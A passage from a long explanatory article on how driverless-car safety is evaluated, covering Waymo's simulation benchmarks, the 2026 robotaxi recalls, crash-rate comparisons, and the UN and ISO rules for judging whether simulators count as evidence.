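The percentages could differ outside Chandler, which has a larger share of cross-traffic collisions than the rest of the Phoenix area. Tuning the software to the 72 crashes might also improve its score without making it safer in general. Waymo therefore considers such crashes for inclusion in a database of several thousand test scenarios.

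### Would the others have behaved the same?

Replacing a driver changes the timing of a crash. Suppose a speeding driver is 100 metres from an intersection, travelling at 20 metres per second, when another car sets off against a red light, and they collide five seconds later. A car keeping to a limit of 15 metres per second would take 6.7 seconds to get there and might avoid the crash by luck, because the other car had already gone. The researchers therefore aligned the vehicles' paths so that a similar conflict still arose.

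The comparison still assumes that the other road user would have behaved as they did in the original crash. This could make the software look better or worse than it is. A driver turning left might have waited if the approaching car had been slower, and a pedestrian might have stepped out because the car was slowing down.

The assumption matters most for the three unchanged collisions, because in all of them another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. On real roads, other drivers rear-end Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-end human drivers, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Part of that difference may come from where and when the taxis drive. But the difference is consistent with the car in front influencing whether the one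 behind hits it, which a simulation with fixed behaviour cannot show.

### An attentive driver as the yardstick

The drivers in fatal crashes are an easy standard to beat, because all of them crashed and police reported that many of those in Chandler were impaired. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, instead uses as its standard a simulated driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". NIEON brakes and steers like a sober person who is always looking at the danger. Its response time depends on how the situation develops, whereas simpler models use one fixed reaction time. Nobody drives this consistently, so NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver.

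The researchers used the 16 responder cases in which the Waymo car had entered a conflict and needed an urgent manoeuvre. They excluded cases in which another vehicle hit it from behind. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions, and NIEON prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON reduced it by 84%, so the software left less than half as much risk as NIEON did.

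A difference of two collisions is too small to establish much. Scanlon and colleagues also report that the software had a lower injury risk than NIEON in every event. If a prevented collision carries no risk, this claim can be true only for the six collisions that NIEON failed to prevent.

The comparison with NIEON also leaves out much of what kept the Waymo car safe. Together, the two studies imply that 20 of the 32 collisions the car avoided as responder never required an emergency manoeuvre, because ordinary cautious driving had kept it out of the conflict. NIEON starts each conflict with the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so it benefits from the same caution. More worryingly, software that approached intersections too fast could match NIEON while driving dangerously, because NIEON would start at the same speed.

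### How the Reference Driver reacts

Waymo (2026) has since developed a more detailed model, the Reference Driver, with Delft University of Technology. Waymo describes it as a careful and competent human driver and uses it to assess how well its own software avoids crashes. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the research behind it.

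Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act so as to keep future surprise low. A driver expects to stay in lane, keep moving and not hit anything, and changes plan when those expectations start to fail. The model turns this into a loop:

1. **See.** The simulated driver judges another car's distance and speed from how large it looks and how fast it grows. For a car of width $w$ at distance $d$, closing at speed $v$, the visual angle grows at about $wv/d^2$. At three times the distance, the same closing speed is nine times harder to see, and growth below a threshold goes unnoticed.
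2. **Predict.** The model generates many possible paths for the other car. It favours paths that obey the rules of the road, until that car starts breaking them.
3. **Accumulate surprise.** In simplified form, $E_t = E_{t-1} + \lambda s_t$, where $s_t$ measures how badly the current plan now looks likely to turn out and $\lambda$ sets how quickly surprise builds up.
4. **Plan again.** When $E_t$ reaches a threshold, the model samples a limited number of new plans, concentrating on the more promising ones, and picks the best it finds. Until then it only extends the old plan.

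The best plan has the lowest expected free energy, which is lower when the plan serves the driver's preferences and yields useful information. The preferences include maintaining speed, staying in lane, avoiding harsh braking and steering, keeping a safety margin, and avoiding a collision or at least making it less severe.

In one simulated run, the car ahead brakes suddenly. The simulated driver perceives this 0.6 seconds later, surprise takes another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold, and moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake takes 0.2 seconds. The total response time is 1.4 seconds. At its starting speed of 15 metres per second, the driver's car covers 21 metres in that time.

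### Checking the model against people

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three situations.

| Situation | Human data | How the model compared |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | Published results from simulators and real roads | Response times and braking strength varied with urgency much as they do in people |
| An oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane | 21 or 22 people for each of three versions, in a British driving simulator | Like most people, it escaped in the steep and shallow versions and crashed in the medium one, but it typically steered at least half a second too late in the shallow version |
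| A car turns right into the driver's path without giving way | 26 people for each of two versions, in a Canadian driving simulator | Median response times generally within 0.2 seconds, slightly fewer crashes than people in the harder version |

The third comparison is the most convincing, because the researchers had tuned the model by hand on the first two and changed nothing before the third. But each situation had only one other vehicle, which followed a set course whatever the driver did. The researchers also wrote a separate set of rules for each situation that the simulated driver expected others to follow. With one fixed set of parameters, the model's response times varied less than people's.

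The researchers then removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. In one version, the model no longer had to accumulate surprise before making a new plan. In another, its predictions had no uncertainty. Either change let it avoid every crash in the harder intersection test. People often crashed in that test, so both versions drove better than the full model but matched human drivers less closely.

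This makes the model difficult to use as a benchmark. In the medium version of the oncoming-car test, where the other car heads straight for the driver, the model crashed in 82% of runs. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%. Driving software that crashed in 65% of such runs would do better than the original model but worse than the one that considers more plans. The original is closer to how people behave, but that does not settle whether a driverless car should have to be only that good.

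The meaning of a crash in such a test also depends on the benchmark. The Chandler drivers all crashed, so preventing any of their collisions counts as an improvement. Against the Reference Driver, a collision counts in the software's favour only if a careful person would probably have had it too. A developer that chooses the benchmark for its own product should therefore publish results against several. Waymo has released the model's research code under a non-commercial licence, which lets academics test it, but its announcement includes no results for its own software.

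### Scenes from a learned simulator

Reconstructed crashes cover only events that have happened. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator that can also generate scenes Waymo's fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant in the road or a flooded cul-de-sac. The simulator is a neural network built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a large collection of videos and generates interactive scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

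Engineers can control a scene by describing the weather or time of day in words, rearranging the road and the other road users, or making the car drive differently from how it drove in a recording. Older simulators often rebuild a recorded scene in 3D and show it from new positions. Waymo says that these rebuilt scenes look unrealistic when the car strays too far from the recorded route, because the cameras did not record what was there, and that the new model still produces a realistic picture.

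The network has to fill in whatever the cameras missed, though. If a parked van hid the pavement during the recording, the generated view behind the van may show an empty pavement or a child. Either view can make a useful test, but it isn't evidence of what was there that day. The simulator is also a learned component, so its errors could hide errors in the software it tests.

The simulated lidar data is probably the hardest part to trust. Ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so the network has to apply what it learned from Waymo's own sensors to objects and conditions those sensors may never have measured. Standing water can reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor, and smoke can scatter it, so a generated flood could look realistic to a person and still have the wrong lidar readings. The lidar data is also generated when Waymo turns a dashcam video into a simulation, although the company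 calls this its most realistic and factual option because it starts from real footage.

If the driving software does the same thing in a generated scene as in the real one, that is evidence of the generated scene's fidelity. For common scenes, Waymo could regenerate drives that it had kept out of the training data and compare the software's detections and driving decisions in the two versions. It could stage some rare scenes by flooding a stretch of test track or using a smoke machine. Nobody can stage a tornado, so generated tornadoes are better suited to finding possible failures than to estimating how often they occur.

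Waymo's announcement contains videos but no measurements of this kind, and The Decoder noted that the company shared no benchmark results or independent evaluation. Akinwande and colleagues did measure the accuracy of their image generator for the taxiing aircraft, but their task was far easier because it involved a single runway and no lidar.

### What the cars met on the road

About ten weeks after Waymo published a simulated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac, one of its cars drove into real flood water. That event led to the first of three recalls in 2026 involving driverless taxis in unusual surroundings. Zoox, which Amazon owns, issued the third. The companies' filings are public through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator.

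| Recall | Vehicles | What happened | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded roads (May) | 3,791 | An empty car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on | Kept cars away from risky roads using weather controls and map changes, with a final fix still in development |
| Waymo, freeway construction zones (July) | 3,871 | Cars passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | Restricted freeway driving, then updated the software |
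| Zoox, smoke (July) | 105 | An empty car entered a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard and stopped | Strengthened measures to keep cars away from fires, then updated the software |

The flood incident was mainly a failure of decision-making. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car had detected the water on a road with a 40 mph limit, and the defect was that it might slow down without stopping. A better detector alone would not have fixed that. An engineer could test the decision without generating images, by giving the planner an input that marks deep water ahead and checking whether the car stops. On the same day, 20 April, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive. This changed the operational design domain but not the software's response to flood water.

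Smoke was also a perception problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox says its software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. The company found no other such event in its records and released an update 25 days after the incident. Other companies had similar trouble. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) quotes the head of NHTSA warning of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency workers.

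The construction recall involved both kinds of failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Six events occurred in Phoenix in April, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. Despite this improvement, on 18 May seven cars entered closed lanes near San Francisco by a different route, driving through the cones from the next lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and started to install new software in June.

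The three filings show that the problems were discovered on public roads, after whatever simulation the companies had done. Simulation does not appear in any of the filings, but this reveals little about how the companies test, because the form is meant to describe a defect and its remedy and has no field for testing. Zoox and Waymo may well have simulated smoke and cones before releasing their updates.

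Fixes and new features can also introduce failures. Waymo's 2025 recall for driving past stopped school buses (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*) covers only software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release, which suggests that an update introduced the problem. Simulation is well suited to catching such errors because a company can rerun all its scenarios on every new version, but catching this one would require a scenario with a stopped school bus.

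### The crash record

None of this means that the cars crash more than people do. The most useful comparison is IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), because its researchers don't work for Waymo. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and judged that police would normally have learned of 22% of them. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes without a human driver on board, over about 50 million miles.

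| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | up to June 2026 |
| Driverless distance | about 50 million miles | about 271 million miles |
| Crashes that people would normally report to police | 68% fewer | not given |
| Crashes with an injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes in which an airbag opened | not given | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | not given | 95% fewer |

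Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which gives the 68% reduction. With 64 Waymo crashes, chance variation puts the true reduction between about 60% and 76%. Coders had to judge which crashes were reportable, which adds some uncertainty, but they would have had to miss about 140 Waymo crashes for the two rates to be equal. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

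Waymo's own analysis gives nearly the same reduction in injury crashes over a much longer distance. The two comparisons are not fully independent, since both rely on crashes that Waymo reported and mileage it supplied. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless taxis often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt. Airbag deployment should depend less on how many people are aboard, and the reduction Waymo reports in crashes with airbag deployment is also 82%.

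Waymo's reported 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on very few events. The company reports 55 fewer than expected, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The distance driven is also close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it matches human drivers. But the serious-injury count does not list deaths separately, and Waymo changed its software many times over those miles.

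Waymo's crash record on the road matches one pattern in the 2021 simulations, where the only collisions the software could do nothing about were those in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. On the road, Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. This is modest support for the simulations, because the 72 reconstructed crashes were all fatal and most of Waymo's crashes on the road were minor.

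Crash rates also miss most of what led to the recalls. Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study period, so the study could not have included the construction zones. Zoox found no injuries from driving into the smoke, and a car that blocks a fire engine may never touch another vehicle. An opinion article in Streetsblog USA therefore argues that federal tests should include emergencies and other exceptional situations, and how the car responds when it reaches its limits. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, warned in Smart Cities Dive against judging the technology by a single incident. Both points are reasonable, because cars can have a low average crash rate and still fail seriously in rare situations.

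### Does simulated mileage prove anything?

Joseph Sifakis, who won the 2007 Turing Award, thinks developers lack a scientific way to show that their cars are safe. In an interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), he dismissed one American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He argued that simulated miles mean nothing unless the company relates them to real ones and states the weather, roads and vehicle set-up. His more fundamental objection was that there is no coverage criterion, a way to show that the tests have included every dangerous kind of situation.

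The first objection is hard to answer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 11 billion real miles would be enough to show that a fleet has 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. A billion simulated miles could repeat the same few thousand situations, and simulated miles cannot replace real ones unless dangerous events occur as often in the simulator as on the road, or the developer corrects for the difference, as in importance sampling.

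To explain why coverage is difficult, Sifakis says that driving involves about 15 manoeuvres, which a developer must check both separately and in combination. Fifteen manoeuvres give 225 possible sequences of two and 759,375 of five, even without varying the weather or traffic. He proposes breaking driving into smaller tasks, starting with deciding where a taxi stops for passengers. He advises Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company working on that task, so he has an interest in the approach.

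Waymo partly addressed this problem in 2021, when Scanlon and colleagues wrote that no single method is enough and that the company combines several. Combining methods avoids relying on simulated miles alone, but all of the methods could still omit the same situation, such as a flooded 40 mph road.

A stronger reply is that a claim about average safety doesn't need a coverage criterion. Real driving produces situations at their real frequency, including ones nobody thought to list, so 50 million miles with 64 reportable crashes is scientific evidence about the crash rate in those cities and years. Sifakis goes too far if he means that no safety claim has a scientific basis. Conventional software doesn't fully meet his standard either, because a test suite can run every line of a program and still miss a combination of inputs that makes it fail.

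But that evidence is available only after the cars are on the road. Before a company enters a new city or opens freeways to its cars, it has to rely largely on tests, so it matters which situations they included. A company could make a simulated-mileage figure more informative by also publishing the conditions it tested, the number of distinct scenarios for each, the share of those the car failed, and the conditions it has not tested.

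## The rules that decide when simulation counts as evidence

Sifakis's objection to simulated miles is a practical problem for approval authorities, the government bodies that in many countries decide whether a vehicle model may go on sale. A developer can show them millions of simulated runs, and the authorities must judge whether the simulator is accurate enough for those runs to count as evidence. In 2026 the United Nations adopted rules on this for automated driving systems, and the standards organisation ISO published a method for checking simulators.

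### Two UN rules under two treaties

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules needed two versions because countries regulate vehicle safety differently. Under type approval, which European countries and Japan use, an authority examines a vehicle model before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator steps in later if it finds a problem.

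UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) is for type approval under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the whole process in every country. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of R185 on 30 July 2026. The regulation takes effect after six months unless more than one fifth of them object, so it can't be in force before late January 2027.

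Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) comes under a 1998 treaty that includes the US. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start putting some or all of such a regulation into its own law. A member that decides it can't must give its reasons in writing. GTR 26 therefore places no duties on manufacturers until a country has put it into law.

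Authorities may have to apply R185 before they agree on how to interpret it. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) contains draft guidance on what evidence developers should provide, but the forum will not vote on it before March 2027.

### What a developer has to show

The new rules contain few tests with a fixed pass mark. In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on the company's safety management system (its procedures for finding and controlling risks), its safety case and its monitoring of cars already in use. The safety case has the same purpose as SMIRK's, but it covers a complete driving system.

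The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, commented on the draft of GTR 26 paragraph by paragraph. In that draft, the assessment had four parts:

1. The authority audits the safety management system.
2. It assesses the test environments, including the simulator.
3. It assesses the safety case.
4. It may run some tests of its own, called confirmatory tests.

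UNECE's *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposed global technical regulation as requiring evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Suppose a developer claims its car copes with drivers who cut in on a motorway. Simulation can cover thousands of combinations of gap and speed. Repeating some of them on a track shows whether the real car brakes as the simulated one did. Driving on public roads shows how closely people cut in, and may reveal situations nobody thought to simulate.

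Because simulation carries so much of this argument, the developer also has to show that the simulator is credible, meaning accurate enough for the claim it supports. Earlier UN guidelines divide credibility into five properties:

- **Capability:** what the simulator can model, and what it leaves out.
- **Accuracy:** how closely its results match measurements.
- **Correctness:** whether its code and data are sound.
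- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need.
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits this driving system and its operational design domain.

A simulator can do well on four of these and still be unsuitable. For example, a simulator that doesn't model standing water may be accurate on dry roads, but it can't support a claim about floods. At GoMentum, the simulator was useful for choosing track tests but not accurate enough to replace them.

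Confirmatory tests let the authority check the developer's choice of scenarios. An explanatory note proposed for the draft regulation and published by UNECE allows these tests inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. For instance, an assessor could put deep water on the route of a car whose domain excludes floods and see whether it stops. The note also allows virtual tests. But if the authority uses the developer's simulator, its tests will repeat any errors in that simulator, so at least some of the tests should take place on a track.

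### ISO's three levels, with a braking example

The UN rules require a credible simulator, but two authorities could still disagree about whether a particular one qualifies. ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506 in October to give them a common method. It covers open-loop and closed-loop set-ups. A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be published faster than a full international standard.

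Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists three levels at which the standard qualifies a virtual test environment: its performance, development and use. The standard can support the evidence for approval under R185 but doesn't replace the regulation's own requirements, so an approval authority could accept that a simulator is qualified and still reject the car.

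Braking is a simple way to see what each level involves. The numbers and checks here are illustrations, not ISO's own criteria. A car that brakes steadily from speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Suppose that on a wet road the real car manages 5 metres per second squared, while the simulator's tyre model gives 5.5.

| Starting speed | Measured braking distance | Simulated braking distance | Difference |
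|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s | 4.9 m | 4.5 m | 0.4 m |
| 14 m/s | 19.6 m | 17.8 m | 1.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 40.0 m | 36.4 m | 3.6 m |

**Performance** concerns how closely the simulator's results match real ones. A team that compared simulated and real stops only at the lowest speeds might call the simulator accurate to within half a metre. At 20 metres per second, however, the real car travels over 2 metres farther than the simulated one before stopping, so it hits a pedestrian when the simulated car stops 2 metres short of her. The comparison has to include the speeds and road surfaces that matter for the safety claim.

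**Development** covers how the simulator came to match the measurements. If engineers adjust the tyre model to fit 20 braking tests and then report its fit to those same 20, the agreement means little, so they need to keep some tests aside for checking. They also need to record each software version, because a later change to the tyre model can undo the agreement. The connections between programs should be checked too, since a test of the tyre model would not reveal lost sensor messages like those in the Pro-SiVIC study.

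**Use** covers how people apply a simulator that has passed the other checks. The team may have tested it only on dry roads at up to 70 km/h, and a colleague may then use it to support a claim about driving in rain at 90 km/h. Someone might also reduce the image quality to save computing time, which would leave the braking distances unchanged but could affect the pedestrian detector.

ISO's method covers validation of the simulation environment as a whole, not of individual models. This is reasonable because the car's behaviour depends on all the models together, but errors in two models can cancel out. Suppose the simulated camera detects a pedestrian 0.1 seconds later than the real one does. At 14 metres per second, the simulated car travels an extra 1.4 metres before it brakes, which offsets most of the 1.8-metre braking error and leaves the total stopping distance wrong by only 0.4 metres.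 At 20 metres per second, the errors cancel less, and the total is wrong by 1.6 metres. Developers therefore need to check the camera and tyre models separately as well.

### Earlier UN and EU rules

Credibility assessment took several years to become part of a worldwide regulation. UNECE set up its working party on automated vehicles in June 2018. *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), from the French transport ministry department DGITM, describes how one of the working party's subgroups developed an approach that combined audits, simulation, track tests and road tests. The subgroup had a working draft on the credibility of virtual testing by June 2021.

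The EU put similar ideas into law before the UN did. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles and includes criteria for judging simulation results. According to a UNECE meeting report, a European Commission representative told the UN forum that the EU had taken the concepts in the UN guidelines into account. The Commission's research centre, the JRC, has since written technical guidance on the credibility check. The UN regulation for driver-assistance systems, in which the driver stays responsible, also has an annex on that check.

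UNECE's *ADS* (2024) records that in July 2024 the drafting group received a proposal to turn the UN's guidelines on virtual testing into binding provisions. The 2026 rules are therefore a less sudden change than their adoption date suggests, at least in Europe, where authorities have had a legal basis for checking simulators since 2022.

R185 may also become a route to approval in the EU. The EU incorporates UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to EU law, according to a Council document on EUR-Lex. If the EU accepted R185 as an alternative, a manufacturer could use the same simulation evidence in the EU and in other countries that apply R185.

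### China and the United States

肖 reports that China published a mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions. A simulator accepted under R185 might therefore need further evidence in China. A draft revision of China's road traffic law would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic offences that occur while the system is driving. That would give companies a reason to find failures themselves, whatever the approval rules require.

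In the US, no authority checks a simulator before a car goes on sale. The Alliance argues that NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the technical facilities for this kind of approval. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective and to concern performance, so a standard can set a maximum braking distance but can't require a manufacturer to "provide a convincing safety case". The Alliance suggests that NHTSA could instead require the documents through a separate regulation and audit them.

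NHTSA wrote in January 2025 that the data, methods and metrics needed for performance standards on automated driving did not yet exist, according to the Alliance. In July 2026 it said it was speeding up work on the first such standards, Streetsblog USA reports. Objective standards would be easier to enforce than a safety case, but if the tests are public and fixed, a developer can tune its software to pass them, and a good result will be weaker evidence of how the software performs in other situations. Drawing the exact speeds and distances at random just before each test would reduce this problem.

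Sifakis, who advises a Chinese taxi company, prefers the Chinese approach. He told 肖 that the US lets safety claims rest on statistics that manufacturers publish themselves and has no clear rules for demonstrating safety. He said China's rules and compliance tests may slow development but will be an advantage in the long run. The Chinese standard isn't in force yet, so there is no evidence that it catches more failures. The 2026 recalls show that the American approach reveals failures, but only once the cars are on the road.

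### What similar rules would mean for power grids

ISO/PAS 34506 concerns road vehicles, but Highways News reports that its principles could also apply to ships and aircraft. The same three levels are useful for judging a power-grid simulator such as Grid2Op, even though a grid controller is not a vehicle.

For performance, engineers could replay real line outages and compare the simulated flows with the measured ones. They have an advantage over carmakers because transmission operators record flows and switching all the time, so they don't need to stage most of the tests. For development, engineers would check that the model's line ratings and connections still match the grid. For use, they would limit the claims they base on the simulation, for example by not treating Grid2Op results as evidence about voltage collapse.

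The EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates the learned component and not the simulator. As adopted in 2024, it treats AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity as high-risk. Developers of such systems must manage risks, test against measures they have set in advance, keep records, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. A developer could meet a target for avoiding blackouts in an inaccurate simulator, so an authority would still need to ask how the simulator compares with the real grid.

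It isn't obvious which grid software counts as a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes these components as ones that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the system to function. A runtime shield that blocks unsafe switching seems to fit this description, but a load forecast probably doesn't, even though underestimating the evening peak can leave customers without power.

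### Evidence or paperwork

Common rules let developers prepare one set of evidence for many countries, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) also describes stronger public trust as an expected benefit. The rules should improve the evidence too, because a developer that has to state the conditions under which its simulator is valid can no longer rely on a graph that looks about right. Steimle and colleagues found that experts still commonly judged simulations that way.

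The main worry about safety cases is that companies will produce them without making the car any safer. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supports safety cases but warned NHTSA that they could become "a documentation exercise" if manufacturers alone decide whether they are good enough. It wants independent experts to check them.

The Alliance also complains about paperwork, but it proposes less outside control as the solution. It objects that the draft's simulator requirements cover the qualifications of individual staff, and it wants assessors to concentrate on the simulator's results. It would also let manufacturers use their own reviewers, provided they are organisationally separate from the developers. Its members would bear the costs of stricter rules, so it has an interest in this position. The objection about staff is only partly convincing, since an untrained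 user can get a wrong answer from an accurate simulator. But a qualification is weak evidence that someone used the simulator correctly, and repeating a sample of their runs would be a better check.

SMIRK's flaws were easy to find because its safety case is public. Commercial safety cases will be much harder to examine because they contain trade secrets and the Alliance wants them kept strictly confidential. Few people will see each one, so those few need access to the data and the simulator as well as the written argument.

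Both organisations criticise the requirement that an automated system be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", because the draft doesn't explain how to measure this. Waymo's Reference Driver is one attempt to measure it, but an authority that accepts such a model also has to decide how good the modelled driver should be.

The Alliance is also right that the draft sets no threshold for when a developer has done enough. An authority could set one for the simulator. First, it could count a simulated pass only if the safety margin is larger than the measured error. In the braking example, a wet-road run at 14 metres per second would count only if the car stopped more than 1.8 metres from the pedestrian. The authority could then pick simulated tests at random and repeat them on a track. If 30 tests all agree within the stated error, the authority can use the 3/n rule to conclude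 with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of such tests would disagree. At GoMentum's pace, 30 runs would take less than a day once the equipment was ready, so a company that wants to sell thousands of cars could afford them.

Regulators have not settled these questions. A UN workshop discussed whether simulation could replace physical tests in other vehicle regulations, using a British and European proposal based on R185. The open issues included levels of credibility, safety margins and the qualifications assessors need, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the new regulations as the beginning of an evolving framework, not as proof that the technology is safe.

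### When the simulator is itself a neural network

The methods for checking simulators were developed for models that contain physical quantities. In the braking example, the error follows a formula, so measurements at 7, 14 and 20 metres per second are good evidence about the error at 17. If the tyre model is wrong, an engineer can find the friction value and correct it.

A learned simulator such as the Waymo World Model offers no such assurance. An engineer may ask it for "heavy rain", but that phrase doesn't specify a rainfall rate, so it is unclear what range of weather a successful comparison covers. Neural networks can also fail between two points where they work, as Inception-v3 did in the braking study. Retraining the simulator may change every scene it generates, including those the team has already checked.

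Wayve, a company that contributed to ISO/PAS 34506, told Highways News that it hopes the document will be extended to cover the latest simulation methods, which suggests that the first edition doesn't fully cover them. A UN group is writing a reference document on AI in vehicles, due in June 2027, but GlobalAutoRegs describes it as covering definitions and uses, so it may not address simulators.

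Much of the approach should still work when the simulator is a neural network rather than a set of equations, because a performance check uses only the simulator's outputs. If the driving software made the same decisions in 300 regenerated drives as in the original recordings, the 3/n rule would put the rate of disagreement below 1% for drives of that kind. The team would have to choose the drives at random from recordings it had kept out of training, and it would learn almost nothing about the simulator's accuracy in floods from 300 ordinary commutes.

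The result would also apply only to the driving software used in the comparison. Suppose one pedestrian detector relies mostly on a person's outline and its successor relies more on the texture of clothing. A simulator that draws outlines well and fabric badly could pass with the old detector and mislead engineers about the new one. Engineers would have to repeat the comparison whenever the simulator or the detector changed, and an approval based on a single comparison could be out of date after the next software update.
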